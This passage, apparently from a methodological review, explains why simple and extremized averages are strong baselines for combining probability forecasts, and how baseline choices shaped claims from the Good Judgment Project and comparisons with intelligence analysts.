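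Small crowds make the most sense when there are many people to choose from, perhaps 30 to 100, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*. They also require past scores that predict future ones. Without such scores, the simple average is the baseline to use.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Clemen found that in many studies the simple average of forecasts performed best or almost best. This is puzzling because it seems wasteful to give a good forecaster and a poor one the same weight. In theory, the best weights depend on the size of each forecaster's errors and how correlated the errors are. Economists call this the **forecast combination puzzle**, and it has persisted despite many new methods. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, note that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in the M4 competition,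 a large contest between forecasting methods.

One reason is that ideal weights are often only slightly more accurate than equal weights. Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The ideal weights are 59% and 41%, which give a mean squared error of 0.590. Equal weights give 0.610, which is only about 3% worse.

The other part is that nobody knows the ideal weights, and estimating them from past forecasts adds error. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give a formula for this cost under conditions that favour estimation. With *m* forecasters and *T* past periods, estimated weights increase the mean squared error by a share of about

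(*m* − 1) / *T*.

In the example with two forecasters, estimated weights need about 30 past forecasts to do as well as equal weights. With 20 forecasters and 40 past periods, the loss in accuracy from estimating the weights is 19/40, or 48%, so ideal weights would have to be better than equal weights by more than that to be worth estimating.

Correlated errors make the problem worse. For two forecasters whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the ideal weight on the first is

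(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 again, the better forecaster gets a weight of 0.92 if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.9, the better forecaster gets 1.29 and the other gets −0.29. A small error in estimating the correlation therefore changes the weights a lot. Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly in practice, and that it is usually better to ignore the correlations. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also summarizes earlier work by Smith and Wallis as showing that estimated weights are often further from the ideal than equal weights are.

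Elliott and Liao also looked at forecasts of US economic growth from 1968 to 2019. They formed all 6,648 possible groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common. The weights beat the simple average every time on the data used to estimate them, which was guaranteed because the method picks the weights that fit those data best. On other data, the simple average did better in about half the groups. Reporting only how well the weights fit past data is therefore the same mistake as picking the best judge in hindsight.

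Some weighting schemes beat the simple average on new data. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that did so. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analysed 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 events. It measured how much each person contributed to the crowd's performance, and a weighted average of the positive contributors' forecasts beat the unweighted average. Elliott and Liao found that weighting helps most when one forecaster or subgroup is much better than the rest, or when errors run in opposite directions. When forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors are positively correlated, the largest gains come from dropping some of them and averaging the others.

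The minimum baseline for a new way of combining judgments is the simple average of the same judgments. The average takes almost no computation, and a method that cannot beat it adds complexity for no benefit.

### When the simple average is a weak baseline

The simple average does badly when its members make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

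σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces the variance only to 0.55σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² from averaging two independent judges. Adding more correlated judges never brings the variance below 0.5σ². This matters for ensembles of language models, which often share errors.

A simple average can also dilute the knowledge of a few well-informed people among many who know little. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, describe an event to which a knowledgeable person would give a 90% chance. People who know nothing should say 50%, so if half the group is informed, the average is 70%. If 90% is the true chance, an informed member can expect a Brier score of 0.09 and the average 0.13. With two informed members among twenty, the average drops to 54% and its expected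 score rises to 0.22, close to the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing. *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem* argues that majority votes have a similar weakness, because they favour widely shared information over specialised knowledge.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found the same limit in data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing random error. If forecasters disagree because each knows something the others do not, averaging also dilutes that knowledge, which pulls the combined forecast towards 50%. A new method can then beat the simple average merely by undoing this pull, which a fixed formula can also do.

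## Comparing with an extremized average

An extremized average is a simple average moved away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, by a fixed formula. Computing it requires only the original forecasts and one extra number, so it is an easy alternative to any complex way of combining probabilities.

### Why averages sit too close to 50%

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, blame random error and missing evidence.

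Random error pulls an average towards 50% because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who ought to say 95% can be 30 points too low, but at most 5 points too high. If three people say 81%, 95% and 99%, their average is 92%, because the lowest forecast is 14 points below the middle one and the highest is only 4 points above it. The median is still 95%. Averaging the forecasts' **log-odds** also gives 95%. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so errors can be equally large in either direction.

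Missing evidence is harder to correct for. A sensible forecaster who has only part of the evidence stays closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know. Averaging the forecasts preserves this caution without combining the forecasters' evidence, and so does taking the median or averaging the log-odds. Baron and colleagues note that the median can therefore help, in principle, to distinguish the two effects.

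This problem arises even when every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is underconfident. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about individual events gives the same probability every time, and one who knows everything says 0% or 100%, so more knowledge means more widely spread forecasts. A combination that used all the group's knowledge would spread at least as widely as the forecasts of its best-informed member, but an average cannot spread more widely than that member's forecasts and usually spreads less.

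### The formula and where it comes from

The usual formula turns the average *p* into

*q* = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*).

It has the same effect as multiplying the log-odds by *a*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With *a* = 1, nothing changes. Larger values push the average further from 50%, and an average of exactly 50% stays where it is.

A coin puzzle in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why multiplying log-odds makes sense. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters must give the probability that it has two heads. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. The two-headed coin was twice as likely to land heads, so the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3.

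If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right answer for the pair. If they watched separate flips, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the right answer is 4/5, which the formula gives when *a* = 2. If *n* forecasters start from 50% and each receives a separate, equally strong piece of evidence pointing the same way, the right value of *a* is *n*, provided the pieces are independent once the outcome is fixed. If they all have the same evidence, the right value is 1. Both forecasts are 2/3 whether the pair watched the same flip or separate ones, so the forecasts alone are not enough to determine *a*.

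The right *a* can also fall in between when forecasters have separate evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability that the next flip is heads is 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. If two forecasters each saw a different head, moving their average from 2/3 to 3/4 would take an *a* of about 1.6.

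In practice, *a* also has to compensate for uninformed people. When half the crowd is uninformed, as in the example from Ungar and colleagues, an *a* of 2.6 raises the 70% average to the informed members' 90%. With only two informed members in twenty, reaching 90% takes an *a* of nearly 14.

Extremizing by too much does harm. Suppose the average is 70% and *a* = 2. Then

*q* = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845.

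Whether this helps depends on the true chance of the event:

| True chance | Expected Brier score at 70% | Expected Brier score at 84.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.150 | 0.128 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.231 |

The two forecasts have the same expected score when the true chance is halfway between them, at about 77%. Extremizing helps if the true chance is higher and hurts if it is lower.

### How overlapping evidence determines the right amount

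Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar generalize the coin puzzle into a model called the partial-information account. The evidence about an event consists of many small pieces, and the event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on those pieces. Forecasters disagree because they have seen different pieces, and the benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who has seen every piece that any of them has seen.

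In the simplest version, each of *N* forecasters sees a share δ of all the evidence, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The best use of their forecasts is to average them and multiply the result by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ).

The averaging and multiplying take place on the **probit** scale, which converts probabilities into positions on a normal curve. It stretches them in much the same way as log-odds do, so the multiplier plays the role of *a*. If each forecaster has seen a tenth of the evidence, the formula gives these values:

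| Forecasters | Evidence in common | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 |

The researchers tested the model on 123 events from the IARPA tournaments, using forecasts from 44 superforecasters, who had ranked in the top 1% of the Good Judgment Project's thousands of volunteers for accuracy the year before. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.132, and the model scored 0.123 without using any past outcomes. Averaging the forecasts on the probit or log-odds scale, without extremizing, scored 0.128, so nearly half of the model's gain over the simple average came from averaging on a different scale.

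### Averaging first and extremizing second

Ungar and colleagues tested extremizing on a much larger group, in a year-long study of more than 2,000 people who forecast international political events. They compared it with two other adjustments to the average, one that gave more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and similar traits, and one that discounted old forecasts so that they lost most of their weight within days. Extremizing helped the most and weighting by test results helped the least.

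Their *a* was between 3 and 4, a strong correction that turns an average of 70% into between 93% and 97%. They averaged the forecasts first and extremized the result. Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging worked much worse, partly because a forecast of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The median, without extremizing, was a close second. This fits the explanation by Baron and colleagues, since the median avoids the pull from random error but not from missing evidence.

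Before the adjustments, teams that discussed the questions did worse than prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. After the researchers applied all three adjustments to the teams' forecasts, the teams did better than the markets. Extremizing was also a step in the All Surveys Logit, the Good Judgment Project method that researchers later compared with US intelligence analysts.

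### When to extremize less, or not at all

Ungar and colleagues did not expect their value of *a* to suit every problem. They suggested that it may be best not to transform when all the forecasters agree. That is sensible if they agree because they have read the same reports. But Satopää and Ungar point out that if several people arrive at 90% from different evidence, the right combined forecast is higher than 90%.

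When forecasters have already talked to each other, their average usually needs less extremizing, because each forecast includes what the others knew. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or none. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later study by Satopää and colleagues, tested this with crowds of ten that mixed team members with people who had worked alone. One of its methods estimates how much of the disagreement comes from different evidence and usually extremizes the average accordingly. When almost everyone in the crowd came from the same team, this method did worse than a plain average of probits, because it attributed random disagreement to different evidence.

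Small groups also gain less from extremizing, as the model's multipliers for three and ten forecasters show. In the same study, the extremizing method was only about as accurate as the probit average in crowds of five, but it benefited more from larger crowds when members worked alone and without training.

Extremizing also assumes that members are not already overconfident. If people say 90% when the true chance is 70%, their average is still 90%, and correcting it requires an *a* below 1 to move the forecast towards 50%. This may be common. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* describes a method that can adjust the average in either direction. Across several public datasets, it made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

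Even the direction can be wrong if 50% is a poor starting point. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so combining what they know should raise the forecast. The standard formula with *a* = 2 lowers it to 16%. One way to fix this is to measure the log-odds from the base rate *b*, which is how often such events happen, instead of from 50%:

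log-odds of *q* = log-odds of *b* + *a* × (log-odds of *p* − log-odds of *b*).

With *b* = 20% and *a* = 2, the forecast rises from 30% to 42%. This version suits questions about rare events, as long as researchers set the base rate from earlier data, not the test questions.

### What each way of combining forecasts changes

Researchers can find out whether a method does more than adjust confidence by looking at which kinds of error it removes. Satopää and colleagues did this with four years of data from the Good Judgment Project. Their analysis separates three influences on accuracy:

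- **bias**, a systematic tendency to put the chance of an event too high or too low
- **information**, the part of a forecast's variation that follows the outcomes
- **noise**, the part that has nothing to do with them.

For forecasts that untrained individuals made 30 days before the outcome, simple averaging reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. It also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Averaging probits reduced noise without most of the harm from added bias and lost information.

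The researchers then built methods that learn from past outcomes, using three components. The first dropped the oldest forecasts. The second gave more weight to people who had been accurate before or who updated often. The third, **recalibration**, multiplied the average probit by one fitted number, which extremizes the average, and added another, which corrects a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

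They tried all seven combinations of these components. Recalibration alone did at least as well as the more complex combinations, which had only slightly more information. When they used all three components, recalibration produced almost all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. The other two components mainly reduced noise.

"Information" has a technical meaning here. Recalibration only applies arithmetic to the average, so it cannot add a fact that no forecaster knew, but it can increase information in this sense by making better use of evidence that averaging had diluted. A complex method that shows a gain in information may therefore have found nothing that a formula with two fitted numbers would miss.

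Recalibration also sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, especially those of untrained teams, where data was scarcest. The researchers suspect it had fitted chance patterns. For superforecasters, a plain average did about as well as the methods that learned from past outcomes, except shortly before the outcome was known.

Prediction markets improved all three components. They added noticeably more information than the method that extremizes without past data, which suggests that trading does more than raise confidence. Their gain was the largest of any method that did not learn from past outcomes, but this does not establish that they beat an average recalibrated on past outcomes.

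### How to fit the extremizing parameter

The choice of *a* gives researchers some freedom to help or hurt the baseline, an objection that *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises against extremizing in general. They can remove that freedom by fitting *a* on separate questions:

1. Collect questions with known outcomes that play no part in the final comparison, preferably earlier ones.
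2. Average the forecasts on each question.
3. Try a range of values of *a*, including 1 and some values below it, and keep the one with the lowest Brier score.
4. Fix that value before scoring any method on the test questions.

Fitting *a* on the test questions is unfair to the rival method in the same way as choosing the best individual in hindsight. Suppose the average forecast is 70% on each of 20 questions, and 70% is also the true chance. About one time in four, at least 16 of the events will happen by luck. If exactly 16 do, the best-fitting *a* is about 1.64, which turns 70% into 80% and improves the score from 0.17 to 0.16. On new questions, the same value would worsen the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22. On the test questions, a rival method would have to beat the unadjusted average by 0.01 just to tie with the fitted baseline.

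When there are few questions, researchers can fit *a* on all but one, apply it to the one left out, and repeat this for every question. They must leave out all forecasts on that question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead leaves out one forecast at a time, and warns that its results may be optimistic because other forecasts on the same question can remain in the fitting data.

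The fitting questions should also resemble the test questions, and the groups should be similar in size and in how much information they have shared. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averaged ten runs of an AI forecasting system and tried several corrections. The average alone scored 0.1140. Fitting the correction on other questions from the same set lowered this to 0.1071, but fitting it on a different set lowered it only to 0.1104.

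If there is no suitable data, researchers can use a fixed value from earlier work. The AIA researchers scored 0.1076 with an *a* of √3, about 1.73, which they took from Neyman and Roughgarden. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that the same value made another AI forecaster slightly worse, raising its score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Researchers who use a fixed value should therefore also report the simple average.

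### Testing a claimed gain against an extremized average

Suppose a group's average forecast is 70% before a discussion and 84.5% after it, for events that have an 85% chance of happening. The expected Brier score improves from 0.150 to 0.128. Extremizing the average of the first forecasts with *a* = 2 gives the same score without a discussion. The members may have learned something from one another, but the improvement over the simple average isn't evidence of it.

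An extremized average can also beat a complex aggregator. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervising model looked for disagreements among the ten runs and searched for evidence to settle them. This method had a Brier score of 0.1125, against 0.1140 for the simple average. Extremizing the runs with the fixed value scored 0.1085, with no supervisor and no extra searches. An extremized average therefore belongs among the baselines whenever a paper claims that discussion or a new way of combining probabilities improves the Brier score.

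Accuracy gives a further check because the standard formula, with any positive *a*, never moves a forecast across 50%. It also keeps the questions in the same order from least to most likely. If a discussion moves forecasts from the wrong side of 50% to the right one, the share of correct answers rises, and extremizing can't produce that gain. If the Brier score improves while accuracy stays the same, greater confidence is a likely explanation. Researchers can calculate both measures from the same forecasts.

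If the new method includes recalibration, the baseline should have it too. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this in a test of whether language models improve on probabilities from an external source. Its baseline recalibrates the external probabilities alone, using only outcomes known before each forecast. On 4,974 questions, the method that also used language models scored slightly better than this baseline (0.0732 versus 0.0757, where lower is better).

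## How the choice of comparison changed the results of human forecasting tournaments

Much of the evidence on averaging and extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project. The project is better known for the claims that it won a US government forecasting tournament by huge margins and that its best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. Both claims come from comparisons that changed several things at once. The project also ran randomized experiments during the tournament, which help separate the effect of better forecasters from the effect of better statistics.

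### The ACE tournament and its control group

IARPA ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament from 2011 to 2015, in four seasons of about nine months each. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues) describes a contest between five university-based groups. Each recruited its own forecasters, collected their predictions and tried to turn them into the most accurate probabilities.

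The intelligence community chose the questions. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe among the topics. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. To avoid obvious answers, the organisers aimed for questions where a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. The four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions with known outcomes, and the median question stayed open for 82 days.

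Forecasters could update their answers at any time. A question's score was the average of its daily Brier scores while it was open, and a method's overall score was the average over all questions. ACE used Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

The official baseline was the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate control group. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, recalled in a 2015 class (Edge, 2015) that IARPA thought beating the crowd's unweighted average by 20% would be ambitious in the first year, and that it raised the target by ten points a year, to 50% in the fourth. Tetlock reported that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

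### What the 60% and 78% include

A chart by Ungar and colleagues breaks the project's advantage into steps. It starts with an outside pool that they call "less good (or less involved)", and the error falls with each row:

| Forecast | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the outside pool | |
| Simple average of the project's volunteers, working alone | The people |
| The project's teams, before any adjustment | The way they worked |
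| Price in the project's prediction market | Trading in place of discussion |
| The teams again, with forecasts weighted, discounted by age and extremized | Discussion in place of trading, and the statistics |

The headline figures compare a method like the one in the last row with a baseline like the one in the first row, so they measure the combined effect of different people, training, teamwork and statistics.

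The project's own groups are much easier to compare with each other. Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three training conditions (no training, lessons in probability, or lessons in thinking through scenarios) and one of four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, trading in a market, or in a team of 15 to 20. Large differences between these groups are therefore likely to come from the training or the way of working.

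Nobody randomly assigned people to the project or to the outside pool. The phrase "less good (or less involved)" leaves open whether the outside pool's forecasters were less able or tried less hard. Most questions become easier as the deadline approaches, so a control group whose members rarely updated their forecasts would score badly even if they were as capable as the project's volunteers.

The separately estimated effects fall well short of 78%, even when combined. *Research summary prediction polling* credits training with a 10% improvement, teamwork with 10%, and the project's algorithm with 35% over an unweighted average, and describes the effects as largely independent. If each figure is a reduction in the Brier score, the three together would leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 53% of the original error, a 47% reduction. The rest of the difference would have to come from the control group being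 made up of different people.

The percentages may not mean what they appear to. Kokotajlo takes "78% better" to mean a Brier score 78% lower, but this does not fit his other figures well. He puts the score of the project's combined forecasts very close to 0.132. If that was 78% lower than the control group's score, the control group scored 0.60, worse than the 0.53 anyone could have got in the second year by giving every outcome an equal chance. If instead the control group's score was 78% higher than the project's, it was about 0.23, and the project reduced the error by 44%. These figures are too rough to show which reading is right. Readers at the time also had trouble with this. The forum post *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* asks who was in the control group and what Tetlock meant by one group doing 10% better than another, and calls the details "oddly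 elusive".

Accuracy figures also need a baseline. *Forecasting tournaments* reports that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. Kokotajlo quotes an average of 75% for individual forecasters in one sample, where chance would have given 47%. If the two sets of questions were similarly hard, the best algorithms therefore beat a typical individual by about 11 points.

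The other research teams in the tournament are a fairer baseline than the control group because they were also trying to win and could also recruit forecasters, train them and use statistics. Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, reports that the project beat these teams by 35% to 72%. This supports the claim that the project built the best forecasting system in the tournament, but it cannot show which part of the system was responsible.

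### Superforecasters and the people they are compared with

At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each condition to become **superforecasters**. From the second season on, it put them in teams together. Selecting people on one year's questions and scoring them on the next year's avoids hindsight. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept about 2% there.

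Superforecasters' later scores reflect more than selection, because superforecasters also worked with other top forecasters and the project paid for them to attend workshops. An ordinary forecaster given the same teammates might also have improved.

Comparisons of superforecasters with other people often use individual scores. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) compares them with users of the company's public forecasting site on days when members of both groups forecast the same question. The average superforecaster scored 0.166, which was 35.9% lower than the average public user's score of 0.259.

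This compares typical members, but someone who wants a forecast from a crowd needs to know how the pooled forecasts compare. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for the 136 questions in ACE's fourth season. The simple average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts scored 0.166, and that of ordinary team members scored 0.228, a difference of 27%. This gap may be smaller than the one between typical members because averaging helps most when forecasters disagree, and less skilled forecasters may disagree more. The two comparisons also used different questions and groups.

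The advantage was still large. The superforecaster teams had 139 members in total, compared with 430 on the ordinary teams. Atanasov and colleagues tried ten pairs of the ten superforecaster teams, each pair with 24 to 28 people. Averaging the forecasts within a pair gave a mean score of 0.176, and every pair beat the project's full algorithm applied to all the ordinary teams.

The researchers divided the Brier score into calibration and **discrimination**, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from discrimination, so greater confidence does not explain this result. Extremizing the ordinary crowd's forecasts could not have closed the gap, because it leaves the ranking of events unchanged.

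### Whether markets beat polls depends on how the polls are averaged

In a prediction market, the latest price is the group's forecast. In a **prediction poll**, people state probabilities and researchers must choose how to combine them. That choice determined which method won in the first large experiment to compare the two.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and followed their forecasts of 261 events over two ACE seasons. People in the polls worked either alone or in teams. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

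A simple average is a poor match for a market price because the price already contains some of these adjustments. It reflects the latest trades, and people who make good bets have more money to move it with. A few people can account for most of the trading. In one of the project's markets, the 50 most active of 535 traders accounted for 70% of the shares ordered. The simple average counts everyone equally, including people who have not looked at the question for months.

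Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed another difference by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people. Each time one of those 535 traders placed an order, they first had to state the probability of the event. The researchers then compared the market price with several ways of combining the stated probabilities on 113 yes/no questions:

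| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also giving more weight to people with good records | 0.217 |
| Also extremizing the result | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the full algorithm | 0.210 |

The market beat the simple average by 0.056 but scored 0.017 worse than the full algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). Dana and colleagues had set the algorithm's parameters using other people's forecasts from an earlier year, so its lead wasn't due to fitting the test questions.

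Discarding old forecasts and weighting people by their records produced 90% of the improvement over the simple average. Extremizing added only 0.007, although it had been the most useful adjustment in the study by Ungar and colleagues. It was applied last here, after the other two had reduced the influence of outdated and inaccurate forecasts. The apparent value of an adjustment can therefore depend on what the baseline already includes.

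The traders could also see the market price when they stated their probabilities. The experiment shows that asking traders for their opinions produces useful information, but it cannot show that an organisation would do as well with a poll and no market.

The average of the market price and the full algorithm's forecast scored significantly better than the market price alone (*p* = 0.004). Dana and colleagues reasonably conclude that the stated probabilities contained information missing from the price. But the average scored no better than the algorithm alone, so someone who already had the algorithm's forecast would have gained nothing, on this measure, by adding the price.

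The timing of the comparison also mattered. In the first half of the time each question was open, the algorithm was more accurate, scoring 0.232 to the market's 0.271. In the second half, the market was slightly more accurate, scoring 0.185 to the algorithm's 0.191. A study that collected forecasts only near the deadline might have found the market more accurate.

### Elite forecasters in markets and polls

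By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to run a market and a set of team polls with them. Atanasov and colleagues (the 2024 study) compared these with an ordinary market and ordinary team polls on the same 136 questions:

| Forecast | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

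Among ordinary forecasters, the market again scored better than the simple average but worse than the full algorithm. Among superforecasters, even the simple average scored slightly better than the market. Overall, markets and polls with the full algorithm did not differ significantly, but ordinary forecasters and superforecasters did (*p* < 0.001).

The researchers also noticed that the comparison was uneven, because their algorithm extremized the polls but not the market price. They therefore extremized the superforecaster market's prices by the same amount, which had also worked best on the previous season's market prices. This improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, closing about 70% of the gap with the polls. Choosing the best value in hindsight would have lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.158. However, Dana and colleagues found that extremizing did not improve the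 prices in their market.

The type of market also affected the results. In a continuous double auction, traders can buy or sell only when someone else takes the other side. A market with an automated market maker always quotes a price, so one trader can move the forecast even when nobody else is active. In the third season, the project randomly assigned people to one type or the other. The automated market did better, scoring 0.211 over 147 questions while the auction scored 0.245. The 0.034 gap is about twice the largest difference between markets and fully adjusted polls in the fourth season. The 2017 experiment had used auctions, so its polls beat the weaker type of market.

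In the fourth season, differences between the superforecaster market and the superforecaster polls could partly reflect who joined each. The project mostly assigned ordinary forecasters at random, but superforecasters who were active in the third season could choose between the market and the teams, and 85 of 107 chose the teams. Most newly promoted superforecasters stayed with the method they already knew.

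### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The claim became a standard argument that skilled amateurs forecast better than experts. People later supported it with a 2015 study, never formally published, by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of ACE, and his colleagues.

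Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which analysts used on a classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that this market received 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between its launch in 2010 and the end of its funding in 2020. Participants traded points instead of money.

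The study covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. A literature review by the research consultancy Arb, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), set out what it had found:

| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project's best algorithm | Volunteers | 0.15 |
| Analysts' market | Analysts with access to secrets | 0.23 |
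| Project's market | Volunteers | About as good as the analysts' market |
| Project's simple average | Volunteers | Notably worse than the analysts' market |

The first two scores give the project a 34.7% advantage, but they come from different forecasters and different ways of combining forecasts. The advantage almost disappeared when both groups used a market, and the project lost when it used a simple average. Whether the volunteers won, drew or lost therefore depended on which of the project's forecasts were compared with the analysts' market.

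Arb's review attributes the 34.7% gap partly to the algorithm that combined the forecasts. It suggests that analysts might have closed much of the gap if they had stated probabilities and IARPA had combined them the same way. Nobody tested this on the analysts, but it fits the project's experiments, in which well-combined polls beat auctions. The draw between the two markets is still impressive because the volunteers had no access to classified information.

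The best algorithm, All Surveys Logit, used recent forecasts from the project's polls, which included thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and test results, and extremized the average. Arb's review at first mistakenly credited the result to superforecasters, as earlier accounts had. Arb changed the wording after a reader objected and a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no group consisting only of superforecasters. The mistake still appeared in the academic literature in 2024, when Atanasov and colleagues cited the study as evidence that elite forecasters in team polls were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

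### Was the algorithm chosen to win?

Goldstein and colleagues picked All Surveys Logit from about twenty of the project's methods after seeing the results. This resembles choosing the best individual in hindsight and could have exaggerated the method's advantage. Hendrix points out in an essay that if twenty methods had no real advantage, we would expect one of them to pass the usual 5% significance test by luck.

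Choosing the best method in hindsight probably made little difference here. Goldstein and colleagues replied that several of the project's other methods were within 2% of the winner. A method 2% less accurate would have scored about 0.153 and still beaten the analysts' market by about 33%. A reader of Hendrix's essay added that the *p*-value for the best method was below 0.001. Multiplying it by twenty, a strict correction for twenty attempts, leaves it below 0.02. The mismatch between an algorithm and a market is a much bigger problem for the claim than the choice among algorithms.

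A less obvious mismatch is that the study compared all the forecasters on a score that only the project's poll forecasters had competed on. The traders in both markets had competed for profits. Many questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and they closed early if it did. Each day then counted for more in the average than it would have if the question had run to its deadline. As Arb's review explains, this rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities than they believe. The review does not estimate how much this affected the result.

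### Good Judgment's reply

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, accepted much of the correction. They wrote that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that the project had no superforecaster market until the year after the study. They defended the 34.7% figure as a result about the project's best methods.

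They also compared the superforecaster market with the analysts' market indirectly. In the fourth year, the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between the superforecaster market and All Surveys Logit. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% in the third year, a superforecaster market might have beaten the analysts' market too.

This argument is suggestive, but it assumes that results carry over from one year's questions to the next. It also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the two methods were equally good. Using the project's ordinary market as the link between superforecasters and analysts gives a smaller advantage. That market did about as well as the analysts' market in the third year, and the superforecaster market's error was 20% lower than the ordinary market's in the fourth. If results carry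 over between years, the superforecaster market's error would also have been about 20% lower than the analysts'.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also found that the finished study cannot have been Ignatius's source, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when he published his column. They suggest that he may have seen second-year results, but they do not know. The 30% claim and the 34.7% result may therefore come from different comparisons that happened to give similar numbers.

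Outsiders would struggle to repeat the study because the analysts' data are largely classified and Good Judgment doesn't know which 139 of that season's 161 questions appeared in both places.

### Does the analysts' market represent expert opinion?

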